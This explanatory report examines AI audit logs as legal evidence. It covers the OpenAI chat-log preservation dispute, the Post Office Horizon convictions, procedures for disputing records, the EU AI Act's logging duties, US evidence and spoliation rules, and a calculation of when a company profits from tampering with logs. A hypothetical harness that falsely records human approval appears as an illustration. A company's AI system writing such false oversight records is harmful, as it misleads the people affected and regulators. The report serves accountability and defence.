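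The duty to save newly deleted data lasted about four and a half months. The two sides negotiated its end, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, terminated it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from.

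The publishers wanted 120 million conversations from OpenAI but accepted its proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, writing that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

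By then, OpenAI had already delivered a version that was nearly useless. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, says OpenAI delivered it on 15 December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. That is roughly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the parties' deadline for gathering evidence. According to the motion, it still hid many of the publishers' names and web domains, which their experts needed to search for.

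The motion also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May order. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample (about 5%) because it no longer had them, and another 731,402 (about 3.7%) because of a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, although these figures add up to about 9%. They argue that the replacements made the sample less representative.

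Salted hashes of the selected conversations, filed with the court at the start, would have shown exactly which ones OpenAI replaced. A neutral custodian holding a full copy under strict access limits could have restored the originals. The custodian could also have tested the redaction tool on a few thousand conversations before OpenAI applied it to 20 million.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered the publishers' July motion in August, accusing them of trying to "rewrite history" and saying it had spent millions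 of dollars on the evidence process.

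## How can someone challenge what a record says?

If an entry was false when the harness wrote it, hashes and locked storage will only preserve the falsehood. Suppose the employee named in entry 4 of the loan log says he never confirmed the refusal. The chain verifies, the checkpoint matches and an outside archive holds an identical copy, so most people would believe the entry over the employee. The lender could append a correction, but it has little reason to, because entry 4 is its evidence that a person reviewed the decision. The employee needs a way to dispute the entry without relying on the lender.

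He or anyone else could challenge an entry on four grounds:

- Authenticity: someone forged or changed the entry after the event.
- Accuracy: the harness wrote the entry at the time, but it is untrue.
- Completeness: the entry is true, but the log leaves out something important.
- Meaning: the entry is true, but it doesn't show what someone claims it shows.

Hashes and checkpoints help only with authenticity. The other grounds need outside evidence or an argument about what the words mean, and several people may want to raise them:

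| Who | What they might dispute in the loan log |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Her stated income or the policy version is wrong, or the log omits a data broker's file |
| Employee named as approver | He never confirmed the refusal, or he clicked a button without seeing the case |
| Lender | The copy of an entry that the applicant produced isn't genuine |
| Model vendor | The model never gave the recommendation in entry 3, or gave it because of the lender's instructions |

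The employee and the vendor need a way to dispute the log too, because someone could use it to shift the blame for a bad decision onto either of them. A process designed for the applicant can easily overlook them.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The worst known failure to let people challenge computer records began in 1999, when the UK's Post Office started installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall the Post Office held them responsible for. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), some employees of the supplier, now part of Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost immediately. But the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate",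 and until 2013 it used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales.

The inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged another 50 to 60 without securing a conviction, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry couldn't establish the cause of those deaths but considers the connection a real possibility. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

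Bugs made some of the records inaccurate. In 2019, in a case brought by about 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years.

Fujitsu also kept a detailed archive of transactions, which could have helped the defence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021, it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had never obtained the archived data. The archive had digital seals, which work much like hashes. A matching seal could show that a file hadn't changed in storage, but it couldn't show whether a bug had corrupted the figures before they were stored.

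Many defendants never tested the records at trial. The inquiry thinks it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. A competent lawyer would have advised that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, while pleading guilty to false accounting might avoid it. An innocent person could therefore have good reason to accept a false record, and the resulting conviction would make the record look more reliable.

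Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The inquiry has not yet published its detailed findings on who knew what. In July, its chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the remaining five volumes were still "some months away", partly because anyone he criticises must have a chance to respond first.

### England's presumption that computers work

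English law once required anyone relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

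This can be unfair to defendants, who have to find evidence they may not have access to. A sub-postmaster could see a shortfall on the screen but not the software, the error reports or Fujitsu's remote changes. Computer Weekly notes that defendants had to explain Horizon's faults to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes other obstacles, including high costs, reluctant disclosure and courts' lack of technical knowledge.

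Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. It worried that a stricter rule could slow ordinary prosecutions, such as driving cases, which rely heavily on computers. It therefore proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and leave out material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

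AI audit records don't fit neatly into either category. The agent's recommendation in entry 3 is clearly generated by software. Entry 4 captures a click, but a program labelled that click "employee confirms refusal", and the label could be wrong. If reform covered only the recommendation, the employee would still face the presumption for entry 4.

On 10 March 2026, eleven months after the call for evidence closed, members of the House of Lords were still asking what had happened to it. They were debating an amendment to abolish the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would have allowed a court to admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Courts could have admitted most routine evidence without extra work, which largely answers the government's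 worry about driving cases.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, so the presumption stayed in place. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. According to a letter from her that he described, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

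According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a faulty record "without having proper access to the system" that produced it. New procedural rules could help even if the presumption stays, provided they make the prosecution disclose error reports and access logs early. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, would go further and make developers and prosecutors prove that a system is reliable. That rule is better when a company relies on its own AI audit records, because usually only the company can test the system.

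### Hashed records in American courts

In US federal courts, a party must authenticate a record, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person do this with a written certificate instead of testifying:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces accurate results.
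- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification shows that the copy matches. This usually means comparing hashes.

Suppose the lender wants to use its loan log in court. A technician, who may work for the lender, hashes the original file and the copy, finds that they match and signs a certificate under Rule 902(14). Before the trial, the lender must give its opponent reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the log and the certificate.

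The certificate shows that the copy matches the file on the lender's server, but the lender could have rewritten that file the week before. An applicant with an earlier checkpoint can test for such a rewrite. She can also accept the log as authentic and still argue that entry 4 is false. If the lender relies on the usual exception that admits regular business records as evidence, she can try to show that the log is untrustworthy because of how the lender kept it.

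The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) is concerned that AI output could reach a jury with no expert to explain it. A party could submit the output under Rule 902(13), or through a witness who only "pressed the button". The committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the same standard to AI output as to a human expert's opinion, which must be shown to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods.

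The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to recommend it for now. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said the problem was already occurring. Many thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

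In June, the committee that supervises the rules sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would do little for the employee because it would apply only to output that resembles an expert's opinion. The agent's assessment would qualify if the lender used it to prove that the applicant was a bad risk, but a log entry stating that someone clicked "confirm" would not.

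### What credit reports offer as a model

Americans have had a right to dispute their credit records since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report, and she can then get a free copy within 60 days. If she disputes an item, the agency must follow a timetable:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Tell the company that supplied the item about the dispute | 5 business days |
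| Investigate the dispute, free of charge | 30 days, plus up to 15 if she sends more information |
| Send her the results | 5 business days after the investigation ends |

The agency must correct or delete an item that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify, so the consumer doesn't have to prove how the error happened. If she disagrees with the outcome, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must include it or a summary.

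The weak point in the process for disputing a credit report is the investigation. In 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the three largest credit reporting agencies passed about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the data. A bank with a mistake in its database may check the disputed item against the same database and confirm the mistake. Horizon failed in a similar way, because the Post Office relied on the system's data and also decided whether complaints about it were justified.

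For AI audit records, a workable procedure would keep the credit-reporting deadlines but bring in an outside judge:

1. Notice: the lender tells the applicant in her refusal letter that a record exists, and sends employees a regular list of the approvals recorded in their names.
2. Access: the person disputing an entry gets that entry, any related ones and the hashes needed to check them. The access rules for withheld material decide what stays hidden.
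3. Deadline: the lender has 30 days to answer, with one possible extension of 15 days. Nobody may delete related records in the meantime.
4. Decision: an ombudsman, a regulator or an arbitrator whom the lender can't choose alone decides any dispute that remains.
5. Linked entry: the log records the dispute and its result, and everyone who received the original entry gets both.

The company that controls the system should have to prove that a disputed entry is right. Credit agencies can reject frivolous disputes if they explain why within five business days. The same rule would address the objection companies will raise, that people could flood them with baseless complaints. Disputes about authenticity should also be easy to settle when someone has a checkpoint.

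### An employee denies approving the refusal

In the loan example, entry 4 gives the employee's user name and the time, 16:47 on 3 February. The employee learns of the entry only when the applicant complains a year later. He says it is inaccurate, and the lender answers that the hash chain is intact. This is true but irrelevant, because he never claimed that anyone had changed the entry.

The case goes to an ombudsman, who asks for the sign-in records for the employee's account, the approval screen's log and the version of the harness in use that day. The account had no open session at 16:47. The confirmation came from the harness, whose code marks a recommendation as confirmed by the employee on duty if nobody responds within four hours.

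The lender's log already has a correction and a redaction after the original four entries. Entry 7 recorded the start of the dispute, so that anyone who read entry 4 in the meantime would know it was contested. Entry 8 gives the result (the hash is again invented and shortened):

| Field in entry 8 | Content |
|---|---|
| Decides dispute about | Entry 4 |
| Hash of entry 4 | b3e7 |
| Raised by | The employee named in entry 4 |
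| Ground | Accuracy |
| Finding | Authentic but false; no person confirmed the refusal |
| Evidence | Sign-in records, approval-screen log and harness code |
| Decided by | The ombudsman, who signs the entry |

The ombudsman should also keep a signed copy, because the lender could leave entry 8 out when it shows someone the log.

The employee was lucky that the sign-in records still existed after a year. If he had regularly received a list of his approvals, he could have objected within days. If the records had been gone, the ombudsman should have marked entry 4 as unverified, and the lender should have lost the right to use it as proof that a person approved the refusal. Otherwise the lender would benefit from deleting the evidence.

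The same code probably wrote false approvals in many other cases, so the lender should have to search for them and tell the applicants concerned. A public count of disputes by type would help outsiders notice such patterns. Many sub-postmasters recall being told that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and they had no easy way to check.

### Rights to correction and explanation in Europe

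Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. The time limit is the same as for an erasure request. The employee has this right as well as the applicant, because entry 4 contains data about him. If he disputes the entry's accuracy, Article 18 lets him restrict what the lender does with the data while it checks. If the lender corrects the entry, it must generally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data.

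A linked correction should usually satisfy Article 16, as long as anyone who sees the false entry also sees the correction. But the right doesn't extend to every bad judgement, only to wrong data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate can't use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, entry 3 is accurate if the agent did recommend refusal, even if the recommendation was foolish.

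The applicant can challenge the recommendation itself under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, not just a formula. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

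Whether she has these rights may depend on entry 4. If an employee really reviewed the refusal, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. The ombudsman's finding removes that argument. Even if the click was genuine, she might cite the court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

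Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the company using the system must, if she asks, clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to see the log itself or to have the decision changed.

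Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That year, the EU agreed to postpone the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The delay doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court or regulator settles this, an applicant would be wise to ask for an explanation under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

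## What does the law require, and what happens when a record is missing?

If the applicant complains a year after the refusal, the lender may already have deleted the loan log without breaking any law on AI. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but this duty doesn't apply yet.

### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the lender bought its loan agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own agent is both. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, but systems that detect financial fraud are not.

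Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains four main duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it covers | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration that the system complies | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
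| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control | At least six months |

The log must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, so the applicant could argue that a lender should keep its log for as long as customers can sue. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and similar institutions must keep the logs with their other records under financial-services law, which may require them to keep them much longer.

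The documents are normally kept longer than the logs. Five years after the refusal, a regulator could read how the vendor designed the agent but might find no record of what the agent recommended. The Act requires national governments to have rules for keeping a provider's documents available if it goes bankrupt, but has no equivalent requirement for the provider's logs.

Article 12 is also vague about what a log should contain. The system must record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified each match. For credit decisions, the Act doesn't expressly require the lender to record which lending policy the agent applied or which employee confirmed the refusal.

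None of the four articles mentions tamper protection or an outside custodian. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the lender isn't a third party to its own system. Article 21 lets an authority demand access to logs that the provider controls. That helps when a provider withholds logs, but it doesn't stop the provider from deleting or altering them beforehand. The SEC's rule for stockbrokers is much stricter about how firms store their records.

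The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed all four duties:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission must write the Act's log-keeping duty into the separate rules for machinery, and those changes should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

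The delay may last longer for existing systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. A lender that installs its agent in 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore avoid the logging duties for years.

### What AI developers promise to keep

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. They can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to keep model documentation, including earlier versions, for 10 years after a model goes on the market. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they also agree to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

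These periods are long enough for most lawsuits, but they cover documents about the model and its incidents, not the model's answers to each customer. The company also stores these documents itself. The code requires signatories to protect them against unintended alterations, which would cover a software fault or a careless employee's mistake but not a rewrite ordered by an executive.

### Standards that are still drafts

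Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has officially listed for the purpose, regulators presume that the company meets the matching requirement in the Act. The most relevant one is still a draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, is also in development, but following it wouldn't by itself create that presumption.

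A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on how AI agents identify themselves and get permission to act is clearer about tampering. Zhao and colleagues quote its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". A working group has adopted the draft, so it has more support than the individual proposals anyone can submit. But it is still a work in progress, and the "MUST" binds only developers who want to claim that their software follows it.

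The draft's seven minimum log fields also include the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect. A compliant log could show that the agent sent an email without showing to whom. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends recording such details.

The IETF draft also excludes the kind of approval that failed in Zhao and colleagues' email case. A click in the agent's own chat window counts as approval only if it is tied to a permission from a separate authorisation server. Entry 4 of the loan log would need similar support.

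The US standards agency NIST has so far taken a narrower approach. According to Zhao and colleagues, its draft on documentation covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later. A lender could fully document its model under that draft without describing the harness that writes the log.

### What US prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking. Prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek.

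The guidance is a nine-page memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche to the heads of the department's divisions and all US attorneys. It uses "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump ordered agencies to adopt in September in place of "artificial intelligence". Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The lender's agent would almost certainly qualify.

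Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned and did, and of what the AI system did. Some of the memo's sample questions go further:

- Can independent staff reconstruct an agent's actions across the company's systems and those of third parties?
- Can the company preserve relevant evidence "when an investigation or preservation obligation arises", as Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, quotes the memo?
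- If the company chose zero data retention, was this reasonable given the risks, and did the company keep other evidence?

A hospital that chooses zero retention to protect patients but keeps a good log of its own could easily answer the last question. A lender that chooses zero retention and also deletes its own logs after 30 days would have more trouble. Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat companies that limit retention because of privacy law.

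Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records. Under most statutes, weak controls don't by themselves prove a crime, and a sensible programme can earn a company credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Prosecutors may give particular credit to a company that detects a problem early enough to fix and report it. This gives an honest company a practical reason to keep detailed logs, because it has to find a fault before it can report it.

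The word "reliable" lets prosecutors ask who could have edited a log, but the memo doesn't require the company to lodge a checkpoint anywhere. The memo is also of little direct use to the loan applicant, because it guides federal prosecutors and she can't enforce it in her own lawsuit.

### Lost evidence in American lawsuits

If the applicant sues the lender in a US federal court and entry 2 has disappeared, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines what the judge can do about it. The rule applies only if three things are true:

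1. The lender had a duty to preserve the entry, because it was already in a lawsuit or should have expected one.
2. It lost the entry because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the entry or replace it from another source.

If the loss harms the applicant's case, the judge can order measures no stronger than necessary to cure that harm. Severe sanctions require a finding that the lender intended to deprive her of the evidence, and even gross carelessness isn't enough. If the judge finds that intent, the judge may presume that the entry was unfavourable to the lender, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the lender.

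| What happened to entry 2 | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The lender's normal 90-day schedule deleted it before anyone could have expected a lawsuit | No sanction |
| The same schedule deleted it after the applicant threatened to sue, because nobody switched the schedule off | Measures to cure the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the loss |
| A manager deleted it so that she couldn't use it | A presumption against the lender, or judgment for the applicant |
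| A manager deleted it, but an archive has a copy | No sanction under this rule, because the entry isn't lost |
| The harness never recorded the policy version | No sanction under this rule, because there was no entry to lose |

The fourth result follows from the rule's focus on lost evidence, and judges have other powers to punish misconduct. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the judge made Tesla pay for the recovery of the crash data. The fifth result is more worrying, because a company that expects trouble is safer under Rule 37(e) if it never creates the record.

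These sanctions are unpredictable, as two cases involving Google's internal chats show. For years, Google deleted many employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. It left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence in a lawsuit over its app store. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. He let the jury in *Epic v. Google* infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company, and the jury found against Google. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in the government's case over Google's search business but imposed no sanctions, because they wouldn't have changed his findings on liability.

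In both cases, an automatic setting deleted the messages, so nobody had to tamper with them. AI logs with short default lifetimes could disappear in the same way. The loan applicant should therefore complain in writing early and ask the lender to preserve the log. The lender would then find it harder to claim that it hadn't expected a dispute.

### When destroying a record is a crime

18 U.S.C. 1519, a US law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record, or make a false entry in one, with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law applies even before an investigation opens, as long as the person acts in contemplation of it.

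That wording covers altering, deleting or fabricating records, and some deliberate withholding. It applies less clearly when someone leaves information out while writing a record, although a deliberately incomplete record may count as falsified.

The law covers bankruptcy cases and matters within the jurisdiction of federal agencies. It usually wouldn't cover a private dispute between the applicant and the lender. But federal agencies supervise much of the American lending industry, so a manager who deleted entry 2 because an agency might ask for it could be committing the crime. Prosecutors would have to prove the manager's intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if the company's retention schedule would have deleted the entry a week later anyway.

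The threat of prison deters individuals more than companies. If the lender asks an employee to delete entry 2, the employee gains little by obeying and could spend years in prison. The law therefore works best when tampering requires several people to cooperate.

### A European presumption that needs no proof of intent

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It gives injured people an easier way to deal with a company that withholds evidence:

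1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to prove that it wasn't.

Unlike the most severe American sanctions, this presumption applies regardless of why the company failed to disclose. Someone injured by a driver-assistance system in Europe wouldn't have to show that the manufacturer deliberately hid a crash file, but would still have to prove the injury and, in many cases, that the defect caused it.

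The duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a manufacturer might argue that it can't disclose a file it deleted years ago under its normal schedule. National courts will have to decide when to accept this argument. If they accept it readily, companies will have a good reason to delete records early.

The directive won't help the loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, and her loss is purely financial. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

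### When does tampering pay?

A simple calculation helps show which of these laws are likely to deter a dishonest company. Suppose the lender would have to pay D in compensation if it disclosed an incriminating log. If it tampers with the log, it pays nothing unless it is caught, which happens with probability q. If caught, it pays D plus a sanction S.

Honesty costs D, and tampering costs q × (D + S) on average. Tampering is therefore cheaper when:

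q < D / (D + S)

In this example, the sanction is €15 million, and each applicant refused under the withdrawn policy would receive €20,000. The AI Act's maximum fine for failing to keep required logs is also €15 million, or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Smaller companies face lower limits.

| | 50 applicants affected | 3,000 applicants affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosure, D | €1 million | €60 million |
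| Extra sanction, S | €15 million | €15 million |
| Tampering pays if the chance of being caught is below | 1/16, or 6.25% | 60/75, or 80% |
| Average cost of tampering if that chance is 30% | €4.8 million | €22.5 million |

With a 30% chance of detection, the sanction easily deters the lender in the small case, but in the large case tampering would save it €37.5 million on average. Deterring the lender in the large case by punishment alone would require an extra sanction of more than €140 million, or more than €1.14 billion if the chance of detection fell to 5%.

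Better detection may be more practical than fines that large. At the detection rates Dai and colleagues measured (37% for human readers, about 95% for an independent ledger), tampering in the large case would cost an average of €27.75 million with human readers and €71.25 million with the ledger. Only with the ledger would tampering cost more than honesty. But these rates assume that somebody examines the record. If auditors checked one log in ten, the ledger's detection rate would fall to 9.5%, which is still high enough to deter tampering in the small case but far too low in the large one.

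The calculation also assumes that a lender caught tampering still pays the compensation. That may be wrong if the lender destroyed the only evidence of what it owed. If the checkpoint proves that entries are missing but nobody can show which policy they named, the lender might pay only the sanction, and tampering would cost q × S. In the large case, that is at most €15 million even if the lender is certain to be caught, while honesty would cost €60 million.

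In a related working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (number 35878, October 2026), the economists Gans and Holden find, broadly, that penalties deter misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it. In the loan example, doubling the compensation to €120 million would raise the break-even chance of detection from 80% to about 89%. A government that increased penalties for bad lending decisions without protecting the logs would therefore give the lender a stronger reason to tamper with them.

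If a copy of a record survives, the company still has to factor in the compensation it might owe. The same is true if the law presumes against a company that can't produce its records, because the court can then accept the version of events that is worst for the company. The EU's presumption is stronger in this respect than the American one, because a company can't escape it by making the loss look like an accident. But it can also punish a company that lost its records honestly, so the company needs a real chance to rebut it.

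In real companies, individuals with their own motives make these decisions. A manager may tamper with a record to save their own job even when honesty would cost the company less, and another may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. A whistleblower can also raise the chance of detection far above what the company expected.

If the lender decides in advance not to record the policy version, it has nothing to alter or delete later, and the only extra sanction it faces is whatever the law imposes for an inadequate log. For credit decisions, the AI Act imposes no such penalty until December 2027.
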